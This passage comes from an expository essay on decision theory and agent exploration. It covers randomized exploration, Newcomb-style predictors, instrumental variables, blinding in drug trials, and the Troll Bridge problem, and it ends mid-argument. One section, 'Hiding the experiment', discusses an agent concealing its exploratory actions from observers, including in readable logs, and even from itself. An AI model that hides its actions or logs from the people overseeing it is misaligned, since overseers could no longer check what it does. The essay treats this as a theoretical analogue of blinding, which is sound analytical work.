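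In statistical terms, the coin provides both positivity and independence. The agent needs many similar rounds to learn from. It also has to assume that an action taken at random has similar results to the same action chosen normally. This may not hold for a security guard who steals once at random, or in a problem called Troll Bridge, where exploration itself leads to a bad outcome.

### The agent must not see the experiment coming

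Suppose a light comes on whenever the coin is about to determine the agent's action. The agent can then learn that taking the $10 bill yields $10 when the light is on. But it has never taken the $10 with the light off, so it keeps its old belief about that case and goes on taking the $5. To prevent this, positivity has to hold given everything the agent knows when it chooses, meaning that each action must still have a nonzero probability given that information.

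Demski and Garrabrant suggest a rule that needs no coin: if the agent is too sure what it will do, it does something else. Garrabrant's version for a logical inductor is as follows:

- If the probability of taking the $5 is below ε, take the $5.
- If the probability of taking the $10 is below ε, take the $10.
- Otherwise, take the bill with the higher expected payoff conditional on taking it.

Whenever the market assigns too high a probability to the agent avoiding the $10, the agent takes it, and traders who bet otherwise lose money. The probability therefore cannot stay too high. Garrabrant finds that this agent converges to taking the $10 in all but about a fraction ε of rounds.

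Agents that search for proofs can use a similar "chicken rule", under which they take any action they can prove they will not take. This blocks step 1 of the argument above. If P had a proof, the agent could also prove that it would not take the $10, and the rule would then make it take the $10. The researcher Jessica Taylor doubts that the rule covers every case, because there might be a short proof of a worthless conditional without a similarly short proof that its condition is false.

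The agent in *An environment for studying counterfactuals* faces the problem of the light, because its observation can reveal whether it will explore. If it ignores the observation, it can compute its counterfactuals but loses any other information the observation contains. If it updates on the observation, some actions have probability zero. One fix is to infer the state of the world from the observation, forget the observation, and then condition on the action. This works if exploration is unrelated to the state of the world.

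### Would an ideal reasoner toss a coin?

An agent that maximizes expected utility never strictly prefers a coin toss to its best option, because the expected utility of a random choice is an average of the options' utilities and cannot exceed the highest of them. If the agent values one bill at $5 and the other at nothing, it values a fair toss between them at $2.50.

Bayesian statisticians, who represent all uncertainty as probability and update it on evidence, have the same problem with randomized trials. In *Randomization in a Bayesian Perspective*, Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1999) quote Leonard Savage, who admitted that a naive use of his own theory makes randomization worthless, but added that this conclusion "does not sound right; and it is not right". In *Why Experimenters Might Not Always Want to Randomize*, Kasy accepts the argument against randomization and recommends choosing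 the assignment that minimizes the expected error. Suppose four patients have severity scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and two of them are to get a drug. Treating patients 1 and 4 gives both groups the same average severity. Random assignment has a one in three chance of putting the two mildest cases in one group and the two most severe in the other.

Another Bayesian objection is to the classical way of analysing the results, which measures how surprising the data are given the other assignments the coin might have produced. Kadane and colleagues argue that this relies on things that did not happen, whereas a Bayesian's conclusions should depend only on the observed data.

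Defenders of randomization have several replies. *Role of Randomization in Bayesian Analysis* (Ghosh, 2005) reports Kadane and Seidenfeld's distinction between experiments to learn and experiments to prove. A lone decision-maker need not randomize, but someone who has to convince others may need to. *Optimal Bayesian Randomization* (Berry and Kadane, 1997) gives a model in which randomizing is strictly the best choice because several parties make different decisions and see different data. *In Defense of Randomization* (Nishimura and Stern, 2009) similarly finds problems when a decision-maker lets a separate researcher pick the sample freely. An artificial agent can be in the same position toward its past self if it learns from a log of its actions that leaves out the reasons for them.

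The statistician Donald Rubin defended randomization for its simplicity. If a coin assigns the treatments, the analyst does not have to model how they were assigned, so the conclusions depend less on getting that model right. In *Arguments for randomizing*, Suppes, who shares much of the Bayesian outlook, adds that physical randomization justifies the independence assumptions that make likelihoods easy to compute. These arguments are especially relevant to an embedded agent, which is too small to contain a full model of its own decision-making. They do not show that randomization is necessary, since Kadane and Seidenfeld point out that any design that runs on "automatic pilot" keeps the experimenter's motives out of the results. But a fixed schedule, such as taking the other bill every twentieth day, would bring back the problem of the light, because the agent could predict when the experiment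 would happen.

Philosophers have mostly argued about whether randomization makes groups comparable. *Causal Inference in Biomedical Research* cites David Papineau among those who say it does, and summarizes the critics' reply that this holds only over an infinite series of trials. In his 1994 article, *The Virtues of Randomization*, Papineau concedes that sound statistical inference does not require random sampling, but argues that finding causes is a separate problem. Even if we knew the exact recovery rates with and without a treatment, we would still need to rule out confounders, and that is the purpose of randomization. An agent's record of its own actions, however long, also leaves confounders to rule out.

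Zeno Swijtink went further in his 1982 dissertation, *Randomization in Experimental Design*, arguing that the Bayesian objection rests on a faulty analysis of what randomizing does and that randomizing can raise expected utility. Several assignments may look equally informative but differ in ways nobody has noticed, and choosing by coin flip keeps those differences from influencing which one the experimenter picks.

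Most of these replies concern the quality of the evidence and do not justify acting at random in a single decision just so that conditional probabilities are defined. In the comments on *An environment for studying counterfactuals*, one reader called this use of exploration a hack. Another asked why, in that case, nearly every algorithm for repeated choices among uncertain options explores. The answer was that early rounds provide information for later ones, which is a good reason to explore but does not apply to a decision the agent makes only once.

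### Exploring only when the information is worth it

An agent can therefore explore deliberately when it expects the information to be worth more than it costs. Suppose it sees a 1% chance that the $10 bill pays $10 and otherwise expects nothing from it. Trying the bill once instead of taking the $5 costs $4.90 on average. If the bill pays, the agent gains an extra $5 in every later round, so a 1% chance of this is worth 5 cents a round. The agent should try the bill if more than 98 rounds remain afterward. But an agent that has proved that the bill pays nothing assigns zero probability to a payout, so it would not try the bill however many rounds remained. Valuing information does not solve the version of the problem that uses Löb's theorem.

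*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) shows how an ideal Bayesian agent can stop exploring too early. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other has a 50% chance of never giving a reward; otherwise, it gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on. The agent discounts rewards by 10% per step. At the start, trying the uncertain action once and then keeping whichever is better is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, another attempt is worth less than 0.46, so it stops. There is still about a 1% chance that the action will start giving rewards, and the agent would never find out.

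### Experiments that cannot be undone

An agent that never stops exploring faces a worse risk. Suppose it has ten actions, one of which would destroy it, and it picks one of the ten at random in 1% of its decisions. Its risk of destruction from exploring is one in 1,000 per decision, so its chance of surviving 1,000 decisions is about 37%, and its chance of surviving 10,000 is less than one in 20,000. Much of the theory of reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards, avoids this problem by assuming that an agent can get from any state to any other, and so can recover from every mistake.

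Cohen and colleagues prove that, under one assumption, any asymptotically optimal agent faces this danger, whether or not it explores by tossing coins. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that a computer could simulate, its expected reward eventually approaches the best it could achieve from its current position. The theorem assumes that the true environment offers no way to stay close to the maximum reward forever. It then follows that, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. They call the second case incapacitation, because an agent that can act freely in the real world can nearly always find a way to destroy itself.

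The proof first shows that such an agent must try everything:

1. Suppose that some situation keeps recurring, and the agent tries a certain plan there only seven times.
2. Imagine another environment that is identical to the real one until the eighth try, after which it gives maximum reward for ever. This environment fits everything the agent has seen.
3. In that environment the agent would pass up the maximum reward again and again, so it would not be asymptotically optimal.
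4. The same argument works for any finite number, so the agent must try every plan infinitely often. If one of those plans has a fixed chance of destroying it each time, it will eventually be destroyed.

The theorem does not establish how soon this happens, and the agent's designers can avoid it by giving up the guarantee. One of the three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, though it bothered him that he might be missing out.

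Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores only by handing control to a mentor such as a human. It is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more. In the long run it performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers falls to zero. In a simulation with a trap and a weak mentor, Mentee did better than both the mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents. But the mentor's choices are not random, which is a problem for an agent learning counterfactuals. If the mentor is a surgeon who operates only on patients who look strong enough, Mentee's data will be confounded unless it sees what the surgeon sees.

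### Exploring only in imagination

Taylor found a way to get some of the benefits of exploration without taking the inferior action. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that is certain to take the $5 can believe anything about the $10. But if it has even a tiny chance of taking the $10, its expectation conditional on taking it has to be accurate.

Taylor uses an imaginary device called a conditional oracle. A program can ask it whether the probability that one program outputs 1, given that another does, is above or below some number. These programs may themselves consult the oracle, so it has to be right about the effects of its own answers. When the condition has probability zero, any answer would count as right. She therefore requires the oracle to be a limit of oracles that give every possible answer with some positive probability. With each of these oracles, the agent sometimes takes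 the $10 and finds that it is better. The answers must still agree with this in the limit, so the agent takes the $10 every time.

Taylor proves that such oracles exist, but doesn't prove that a computer could run one. She also finds a problem when there are more than two actions. Suppose one part of an agent can either take nothing or pass control to a second part, which chooses between payoffs of 0.5 and 1. In the nearby cases, the first part might be slightly more likely to take nothing when the second part would choose 1. The second part then chooses 0.5 to avoid getting nothing, even though the first part never actually takes nothing.

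### Testing whatever promises more

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, avoid defining what an untaken action would have paid. In each round their agent chooses an option and estimates its reward. It also considers many hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent must meet two requirements:

- Its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run.
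- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if, over these tests, the total shortfall from what was promised grows without limit.

An auction can produce such an agent. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to its wealth. The winner pays its bid, then receives the reward the agent gets by following its recommendation. Hypotheses also get small allowances, so one that has lost all its wealth can eventually bid again.

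The agent gets $10 whenever it tests the hypothesis "take the $10 and get $10", so it can reject that hypothesis only finitely many times. The belief that the $10 pays nothing cannot prevent these tests, because only promised payoffs above the agent's estimate matter. In the long run, the agent almost always takes the $10. Similarly, if Newcomb's predictor is always right, one-boxing pays a million every time the agent tries it, so the agent learns to one-box.

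Oesterheld and colleagues do not require randomization. The usual reason to require it is to minimize regret, the gap between what an agent earns and what another option would have paid. They show that minimizing regret can lower an agent's earnings in a version of Newcomb's problem. Let p be the agent's probability of choosing the first option, which pays 1/4 + p/2. The second option always pays p/4 more. An agent that always chooses the first option earns 0.75 and has a regret of 0.25. One that always chooses the second has no regret but earns only 0.25.

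The theory also has drawbacks. Its guarantees apply only in the long run, and it evaluates each choice by its immediate reward. If a hypothesis keeps predicting a high reward for an irreversible action, the agent will eventually take that action to test the hypothesis.

### Repeating what has paid off

A simpler way to learn is to repeat actions that were followed by high rewards in similar situations, a principle psychologists call the law of effect. *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory* (Oesterheld, 2018) shows that such a learner ends up following EDT, because the average reward that followed an action estimates E[U | A = a], the quantity EDT maximizes. If past one-boxers averaged $990,000 and past two-boxers $11,000, the learner takes one box. It would also refuse the drug in the infection example if its records came from people who had chosen for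 themselves whether to take it.

An agent that explores at random also averages the rewards that followed each action, but it can reach the opposite conclusion because its actions vary for a different reason. In the past players' records, the choices varied with the players' predispositions, which the predictor had read. Suppose instead that an agent is disposed to one-box, and a coin that the predictor cannot foresee makes it take both boxes in 2% of rounds. The predictor fills the closed box every time, so one-boxing earns $1,000,000 and the occasional two-boxing earns $1,001,000. The agent learns to two-box. Once the predictor notices, she leaves the box empty, so two-boxing earns $1,000 and the occasional one-boxing earns nothing. Two-boxing still earns more in the agent's recent experiments, so the agent concludes that it was right to switch, although it earned about a thousand times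 as much before switching.

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) prove that reinforcement learners that estimate the value of each action can settle only on a ratifiable policy, one whose actions still look best once the agent takes the policy as given. When the predictor responds to the policy, this rules out a policy of always one-boxing but doesn't rule out a policy of always two-boxing.

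## What happens to randomization when a predictor can foresee the coin?

The agent that took both boxes at random in 2% of rounds learned to take both boxes because the predictor could not foresee its coin. If the predictor had foreseen the coin, the agent would have learned from the same experiment to take one box. To see why, we can treat the coin as an instrument and calculate the Wald ratio, which is the coin's effect on the outcome divided by its effect on the action.

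### The same experiment with two predictors

Suppose half of all players are disposed to take one box and half to take both. Players who choose for themselves act on their dispositions, and the predictor is right about 99% of them. One-boxers then average $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000, so comparing these averages gives an estimated effect of two-boxing of −$979,000.

An experimenter now tosses a fair coin for each player and recommends taking both boxes on heads and one box on tails. A fifth of the players follow the recommendation, with equal numbers from each disposition, and the rest ignore it. So 60% of players take both boxes after heads and 40% after tails.

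| What the predictor foresees | Toss | Took both boxes | Closed box full | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispositions only | Heads | 60% | 50% | $500,600 |
| Dispositions only | Tails | 40% | 50% | $500,400 |
| The coin as well | Heads | 60% | 40.2% | $402,600 |
| The coin as well | Tails | 40% | 59.8% | $598,400 |

If the predictor reads only dispositions, the ratio is $200 / 0.2 = $1,000, which is CDT's figure for what two-boxing adds. If she also foresees the toss and knows who will obey it, she is right about 99% of all choices, and the ratio is −$195,800 / 0.2 = −$979,000. This equals the plain difference in average payoff between two-boxers and one-boxers, which the instrument was supposed to correct. For a predictor with accuracy R, the second ratio is $1,000 − $1,000,000 × (2R − 1), which is negative whenever R exceeds 50.05%, the same threshold above which EDT recommends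 one box.

A little foresight is enough to reverse the ratio's sign. If the predictor guesses the toss correctly 50.1% of the time and bases her predictions for the obedient players on that guess, with her usual 1% error, the ratio is −$960.

### Two ways to foresee a coin

The predictor might see the toss before she fills the box. Or she might fill the box first, but know the seed, the starting number from which a computer generates its "random" tosses. These situations have different causal graphs:

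```
She sees the toss:    coin → choice → winnings
                      coin → prediction → winnings

She knows the seed:   seed → coin → choice → winnings
                      seed → prediction → winnings

In both:              disposition → choice
                      disposition → prediction
```

If the predictor sees the toss, exclusion fails because the coin affects the winnings other than through the player's choice. If she knows the seed, independence fails because the seed is a common cause of the toss and the box's contents. Players who get heads were already more likely to have an empty box, even though the coin influences nothing in the past. *Necessary and Probably Sufficient Test for Finding Valid Instrumental Variables* (2018) identifies these two faults as the common ways for any instrument to fail.

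Both graphs produce the same table, but they give different advice to a CDT agent who can rig the coin. If the predictor is going to look at the coin, forcing heads causes an average loss of $195,800 per player. If she has already filled the box using the seed, forcing heads gains a player $200 on average, because a fifth of players obey the coin and collect an extra $1,000.

Pearl's test for instruments detects neither fault. Among players who get heads, 59.4% take both boxes and find the closed one empty, and 0.6% take both and find it full. Both shares are higher than among players who get tails, so the test adds them, and the total of 60% is well below the limit of 100%. The total for one-boxing is the same. The data pass because they also fit a game in which the host fills the box *after* watching the player choose, and makes a mistake 1% of the time. In that game the coin would be a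 valid instrument, and two-boxing really would cost $979,000. The two games differ only in the order of events, which the player has to know from a source other than the data.

### Is −$979,000 an error?

A causal decision theorist will say that the −$979,000 is not the effect of two-boxing on anyone, because every player in both groups gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes. An economist who learned that a draft lottery had kept some men in education would not attribute the whole difference in earnings to military service. Similarly, an analyst who learned that the predictor had the seed should not attribute the whole −$979,000 to two-boxing.

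Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, defends two-boxing for predictors that could exist today. Such a predictor might sort people by traits such as education and blood pressure, then predict the usual choice for each category, but this method would not let her foresee a coin. Neal thinks that near-perfect prediction would require simulating the player's thoughts, and that the simulation would have to include the player's surroundings, perhaps even coins in flight. On a functionalist view of consciousness, the simulated player is conscious too, so a player at the boxes cannot tell whether she is the real player or the simulated one. If she is the simulated one, her choice causes the prediction. Neal concludes that CDT then recommends taking one box. If so, CDT recommends one box against the predictor best able to foresee a coin. Someone who denies that a simulation could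 be conscious can reject the argument.

One-boxers, who object that an unforeseeable coin measures the wrong thing, have a different reason to trust the −$979,000 figure. A foreseeable coin preserves the connection between choice and prediction that makes this a Newcomb problem. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein (2017) argue that an agent should ask which output of its decision function would lead to the best outcome, rather than which physical act would. If the predictor has run the same function with the same seed, its output and the agent's change together, so the agent does better if the function returns "one box".

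In *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem*, the physicist Eric Cavalcanti (2009) points out that a CDT agent can lose this game forever without changing its mind. Its causal beliefs already imply that two-boxers will find the box empty, so losing is no evidence against those beliefs. Cavalcanti quotes the philosopher David Lewis, who accepted this and said that "the riches were reserved for the irrational".

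Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, proposes judging decision theories by what would happen if someone enforced each one across a population, for example through education. Suppose a lottery randomizes people's schooling rather than their choices. Before the predictor examines anyone, it sends half the population to a school that produces reliable two-boxers and the other half to one that produces reliable one-boxers. The two-boxers end up with $979,000 less on average, and both camps can accept this as the effect of the schooling. They disagree about whether it should matter to a former pupil standing in front of the boxes. Randomizing that pupil's choice with a coin can't settle the disagreement, because the result depends on whether the predictor can foresee the coin. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to *define* the alternatives by random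 variation, since "what would happen if I took both boxes" would have a different answer for each kind of coin.

### Dice at the boxes

A player with dice that nobody can foresee may do better than both one-boxers and two-boxers. *Cheating Omega*, an online forum post, works through the case of quantum dice. If the predictor always guesses the likelier choice, a player can toss a coin twice and take both boxes only if it lands heads both times. The predictor expects one-boxing and fills the box, so the player averages $1,000,250. The player can bring this average close to $1,000,500 by making two-boxing almost as likely as one-boxing.

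Robert Nozick blocked the trick when he published the problem, by stipulating that the predictor leaves the closed box empty if she foresees that the player will consciously randomize. A player who tosses a fair coin then gets $1,000 or nothing, for an average of $500. The coin is still a valid instrument among players who toss it and shows that two-boxing adds $1,000, but they give up almost a million dollars to learn this. Neal compares the rule to emptying the box whenever the player's reasoning involves logarithms, and finds it unmotivated.

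Without the rule, though, the predictor's 99% accuracy no longer guarantees that a player's choice gives her evidence about what is in the opaque box. Neal imagines that half of all players one-box with probability 0.8 and half with probability 0.2, and that the predictor can tell the two groups apart perfectly. The predictor is then right 80% of the time. But a player who has settled on 0.8 can work out that the opaque box is full, and she learns nothing more about its contents from her final choice. After she randomizes, then, even EDT would have her take both boxes.

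Scott Aaronson suggested a version that handles randomized choices better. If the predictor foresees that a player will one-box with probability p, she fills the box with probability p. The player's expected payoff is $1,000,000 × p + $1,000 × (1 − p), which is highest when p = 1, so EDT recommends always taking one box. CDT treats the chance that the box is full as fixed, so it recommends p = 0.

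We can estimate the effect of two-boxing in this game with two different instruments. Suppose every player must obey a die, which lands on "both boxes" 60% of the time for half the players and 40% of the time for the other half. The predictor knows which die each player has, but not how it will land. If we use the landing as the instrument and compare players with the same type of die, two-boxing adds $1,000. If we use the type of die instead, the two groups average $400,600 and $600,400, and dividing the difference in payoffs by the difference in two-boxing rates gives −$199,800 / 0.2 = −$999,000. Both instruments are random, but the estimates differ because the predictor can respond to the type of die and not to the landing.

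In *The law of effect, randomization and Newcomb's problem*, Oesterheld (2018) examines how randomizing affects a learner that repeats whatever has paid off. What the learner chooses depends on which rounds it averages. Suppose an agent normally one-boxes but tosses a fair coin in 4% of rounds, and the predictor never errs and follows Nozick's rule, leaving the opaque box empty whenever it foresees a toss. Across all rounds, one-boxing averages about $980,000 and two-boxing $1,000, so the agent keeps taking one box. If it looks only at the rounds with a toss, as a statistician would recommend, one-boxing averages nothing and two-boxing $1,000, so it learns to take both.

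### Paying for an unpredictable coin

Arif Ahmed's *Dicing with Death* (2014) returns to the problem in which an agent chooses between Damascus and Aleppo while Death waits in the city he predicted the agent would choose. Ahmed adds a merchant who, for a small fee, offers to pick the city with a coin whose outcome even Death cannot foresee. Lu's *On Dicing with Death* restates Ahmed's proof that CDT never recommends the coin. Let survival be worth 10, let the fee be d, and let p be the agent's probability that Death is in Damascus.

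- Going to Aleppo is worth 10p.
- Staying in Damascus is worth 10(1 − p).
- Tossing the coin is worth 5 − d.

The values of the two cities add up to 10, so one of them is always at least 5, which is higher than the coin's value. EDT gives each city a value near 0, because Death will almost certainly be there too, so it recommends paying for the coin. *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023) finds that EDT makes the same recommendation in a formal model, even when Death can toss a coin of his own.

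Using the merchant's coin as an instrument would correctly show that the two cities are equally dangerous. This doesn't help the agent, because it is safer when it is unpredictable, whichever city it goes to. Comparing the two cities cannot measure that benefit, because the coin chose the destination in both cases.

In a reply that is also called *Dicing with death*, Wolfgang Schwarz makes the point he also makes about Adversarial Offer, that a CDT agent that deliberates ends up undecided, and that whatever breaks the tie will look to it like chance. The result depends on what Death can foresee:

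| Death foresees | CDT's average, if it stays undecided | EDT's average |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the tie-break | 5 | 5 − d |
| Only the coin | 5 | 0 |
| Only the tie-break | 0 | 5 − d |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Ahmed's argument needs the third row. Even there, Schwarz doubts that CDT recommends staying undecided. An undecided agent knows that Death will foresee how the tie breaks, so every definite option looks better than indecision. But if the agent becomes sure that it will pay for the coin, going straight to a city looks slightly better than paying. No choice is stable, and Schwarz suggests that decision theory may give no recommendation here, or may need an extra rule for ranking unstable choices. One natural ranking puts paying for the coin first. Schwarz also tests the intuition behind Ahmed's case by supposing that the agent must give up both arms, instead of a small fee, to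 use the coin. An agent that was confident it would give up its arms would have a fair chance of surviving with them if it went straight to Aleppo.

Lu compares two goalkeepers who each save 99% of penalties. The kicker has a gadget that randomizes the direction of the kick but leaves a small scar. The first keeper reads the kicker's movements at the last moment. The gadget prevents this, and CDT recommends using it. The second keeper picks a side when the kicker walks onto the pitch and then closes his eyes. Lu thinks that against this keeper the gadget leaves a scar without helping the kicker score, and that Death resembles this keeper. But if the second keeper's record is accurate and he cannot foresee the gadget, a kicker who uses it scores half the time, while one who doesn't scores once in a hundred. Lu grants that CDT agents do badly if the case is possible and they cannot randomize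 for free, but attributes this to the situation rather than the theory.

Lu also doubts that the case is possible, because even a perfect simulation of the agent's deliberation would end in a tie, and Death could not predict how the agent would break it. This might be true of a person who breaks the tie by some process outside her reasoning. It is less plausible for a computer program, which breaks ties by doing more computation.

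### Random to whom?

Cavalcanti notes that predicting a program is not mysterious, since one can run another copy of it with the same inputs. If the program uses random numbers, they usually come from a pseudorandom generator, which expands a short seed into a long sequence of digits. Cryptographers call a generator pseudorandom if no program that lacks the seed and runs in a feasible time can tell its output from true coin tosses noticeably better than by guessing. This definition depends on how much computing the observer can do.

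A 32-bit seed has about 4.3 billion possible values, so a predictor who has seen some of the agent's earlier tosses can try every seed on an ordinary computer, find the one that fits, and calculate the next toss. A 128-bit seed has about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and trying them all at a billion billion per second would take more than ten trillion years. A predictor with a copy of the agent's memory doesn't need to search. In Neal's human equivalent, a player decides to take one box if the digits of her phone number add up to an even number. She probably doesn't know the answer until she does the sum, but anyone with her number could have done it earlier.

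The same generator can therefore make two-boxing appear to gain $1,000 against one predictor and lose $979,000 against another. An agent cannot rule out the second case by testing its own digits for patterns, because it may lack the computing power to find the patterns that a predictor uses. Medical trials can use pseudorandom numbers safely because the severity of an infection does not depend on a prediction of the generator's output. For an agent among predictors, Demski's assumption that randomization can be implemented holds only if the generator is secure against all of them.

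An agent could instead generate its coin tosses from a physical process, such as circuit noise, after the predictor has committed to a prediction. This works if the noise shares no cause with the prediction.

### The same assumption in physics

Physicists make a similar assumption in Bell's theorem, which concerns pairs of particles measured far apart. John Bell assumed that the choice of measurement on one particle does not influence the result on the other, and that the particles' hidden properties are independent of which measurements the experimenters choose. A certain combination of correlations then cannot exceed 2, but quantum mechanics allows about 2.83, and experiments have found values above 2. One explanation, called superdeterminism, is that the hidden properties and the experimenters' choices share a cause, as the prediction and the choice do in Newcomb's problem. Cavalcanti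 shows that CDT's formula has the same form as Bell's assumptions, because it weights causal hypotheses by probabilities that do not depend on the act. In his game, Alice can take $1,000 or play for $1 million, which she wins if the combination exceeds 2.8. Nearly everyone who plays wins. But if she follows CDT and believes in superdeterminism, she expects a value of at most 2 and takes the $1,000. Cavalcanti argues that any confidence in superdeterminism, however small, causes trouble for CDT. With these stakes, though, she would refuse to play only if she were more than 99.9% confident in it.

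Quantum mechanics can also make a sound instrument fail a test. In *Quantum Violation of an Instrumental Test* (2018), Chaves, Carvacho and colleagues used pairs of entangled photons. The instrument was a setting with three values that determined how they measured the first photon, and that result determined how they measured the second. With a valid instrument and ordinary hidden causes, a certain combination of the results cannot exceed 3, but they measured 3.258 ± 0.020. Explaining this without quantum mechanics requires giving up exclusion or independence, as with the foreseen coin. Chaves and colleagues calculate that the setting would have to influence the second result directly by at least 0.0645 on their scale, and *Causal inference with imperfect instrumental variables* (2021) calculates how far the setting would have to depend on the hidden cause. *Quantum violations in the Instrumental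 scenario* (2018) derives closely related inequalities from the inequality in Bell's experiment. Pearl reasoned that if a randomized instrument fails his test, it must affect the outcome directly. An entangled common cause can also explain the failure when the instrument has three values, but not when the instrument, action and outcome have only two values each, as in the drug trial.

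## What if the world responds to the experiment and not to the act?

Even a coin flip that nobody can predict will mislead an agent if the outcome depends on whether the agent is experimenting. Under Nozick's rule, for example, the predictor leaves the closed box empty for any player who randomizes, whichever way the coin lands. Let Z be 1 in a round when the agent explores and 0 when it chooses for itself, and let Y(z, x) be its payoff from action x when Z = z. The exclusion restriction requires Y(1, x) = Y(0, x).

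Suppose an agent can cross a bridge or stay where it is. A troll lets it cross safely in ordinary rounds but blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses as an experiment.

| | Stay | Cross |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary round (Z = 0) | 0 | +10 |
| Exploratory round (Z = 1) | 0 | −10 |

In 2% of rounds, the agent explores by tossing a fair coin to decide whether to cross. If it compares crossing with staying in those rounds, it estimates the effect of crossing as −10, although an ordinary crossing gains 10. More data won't correct this error and will make the agent more confident in its estimate. The comparison correctly measures the effect of crossing in exploratory rounds, Y(1, cross) − Y(1, stay), but to make an ordinary choice the agent needs the effect in ordinary rounds, Y(0, cross) − Y(0, stay).

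Using exploration as the instrument doesn't help. If the agent normally stays, exploring raises its crossing rate from 0% to 50% and lowers its average payoff from 0 to −5, so the Wald ratio is −5 / 0.5 = −10. If it normally crosses, exploring lowers its crossing rate from 100% to 50% and its average payoff from 10 to −5, so the ratio is −15 / −0.5 = +30.

An agent that ignores the statistician's advice and averages all its crossings may do better. If it starts out crossing, in 1,000 rounds it makes 980 ordinary crossings and about 10 exploratory ones. Together these average +9.8, so it keeps crossing. If it starts out staying, it crosses only as an experiment and loses 10 each time, so it keeps staying. The agent that normally crosses could also discover the violation of exclusion by recording exploratory and ordinary rounds separately, but the agent that normally stays has no ordinary crossings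 to compare.

### Trials that change what they study

Social scientists face a similar problem because people can respond to being in a trial. The economist James Heckman calls one form of it randomization bias. In *Randomization and Social Policy Evaluation Revisited* (1991), he points out that trials of job-training programmes assume that randomizing admission does not alter the programme. But a lottery makes admission uncertain, which may deter cautious applicants or stop people from preparing for the course. Training centres may also have to accept less suitable applicants to fill both the training group and the comparison group.

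Suppose a programme normally attracts equal numbers of cautious people, who gain $3,000 a year from it, and bold people, who gain $1,000. The average gain is $2,000. If a lottery drives away all the cautious applicants, even a perfectly conducted trial will measure a gain of only $1,000. Heckman notes that the trial would still give the right answer if everybody gained the same amount, or if the differences in gains did not affect who enrolled. He points out that trainees, unlike the plots of land in early fertilizer experiments, can anticipate their treatment and opt out of it. He found it harder to establish how large the bias is in practice, because most of the social experiments tested new pilot programmes that had never run without a lottery.

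An agent's exploration could similarly change the situations it meets. If customers know that an agent acts at random in one task out of fifty, they may give it only unimportant tasks. The agent would then learn little about important tasks from its experiments.

People may also behave differently because they know someone is studying them (the Hawthorne effect), or feel better because they expect a treatment to work (one source of the placebo effect). *Placebo and the law of identification* describes a trial in which Rutherford and colleagues told one group of depressed patients that they would certainly receive an effective antidepressant, citalopram, and told another group that they might receive either citalopram or a placebo. The patients who were certain of getting the drug had higher expectations, and 53.8% of them responded, compared with 25% of the other group. Expectation may not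 explain the whole gap, because the 25% figure may include patients who took the placebo. *Functional Neuroimaging Correlates of Placebo Response* reviews a similar trial of 23 patients in which, before anyone had taken a pill, expectations improved more among patients who learned that they would certainly get the drug.

A cleaner design gives everyone the same drug and varies only what they believe about it. *Expectancy effects on serotonin and dopamine transporters during SSRI treatment* describes a trial in which 27 patients with social anxiety disorder all took the same daily dose of escitalopram. The researchers told 14 of them what it was and told the other 13 that it was a different drug, which would not improve their symptoms. If Z is what patients are told, the difference in outcomes between the groups estimates Y(1, x) − Y(0, x) for a single treatment x, which should be zero if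 exclusion holds.

### Hiding the experiment

Doctors try to protect exclusion by blinding, or keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. *Disentangling pharmacological and expectation effects in antidepressant discontinuation* describes a design in which all the tablets look identical, so in the blinded groups neither patients nor staff know who is still taking the drug. Patients on the drug and on placebo then have the same expectations, and staff cannot treat them differently. Randomization alone does not achieve this. Deaton and Cartwright (2016), in *Understanding and Misunderstanding Randomized Controlled Trials*, warn that randomization does not make the groups alike in everything but the treatment.

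But blinding hides only the result of the coin toss. Patients still know they are in a trial and may be taking a placebo, which can weaken their response even if they are on the drug. *Significance of Participants' Expectations in Managing the Placebo Effect in Antidepressant Research* reports that patients respond to the same antidepressant more often in trials where they are less likely to get a placebo. A blinded trial can therefore compare drug and placebo fairly and still be a poor guide to how patients respond when a doctor simply prescribes the drug. Likewise, the exploratory rounds of the agent at the bridge compare crossing and staying fairly but are a poor guide to ordinary rounds.

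For an agent, the equivalent of blinding would have to hide that it is exploring at all. An exploratory crossing would have to look like an ordinary one to everyone whose response matters, including in its timing and in any logs they can read. The agent might also need to hide the experiment from itself, if knowing about it would make the agent cross less carefully. None of this would work against a troll that can read the agent's memory.

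Even a troll that sees only the agent's actions may be able to tell when the agent is exploring. If the agent crosses only to explore, the troll can infer that every crossing is an experiment. If the agent crosses deliberately in 1% of rounds and by coin toss in another 1%, the troll has only an even chance of guessing correctly whether a given crossing is exploratory. Blinding is therefore least effective for actions the agent never takes deliberately, which are also the ones it most needs to explore.

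### An agent that proves the bridge will blow up

An agent can also talk itself out of crossing. In *Troll Bridge*, Abram Demski presents a problem based on results by the researcher Sam Eisenstat, in which the troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason". In the basic version, the agent reasons using Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and the dumb reason is that PA is inconsistent, meaning that it proves a contradiction. The payoffs are:

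- −10 if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent
- +10 if the agent crosses and PA is consistent
- 0 if the agent stays

The agent searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take this action, my payoff is u" and takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove. If it finds no useful proof, it stays. This design avoids the mistake in the five-and-ten problem. But let P be the statement "if the agent crosses, its payoff is −10".

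1. Suppose that PA proves P and that the agent crosses anyway.
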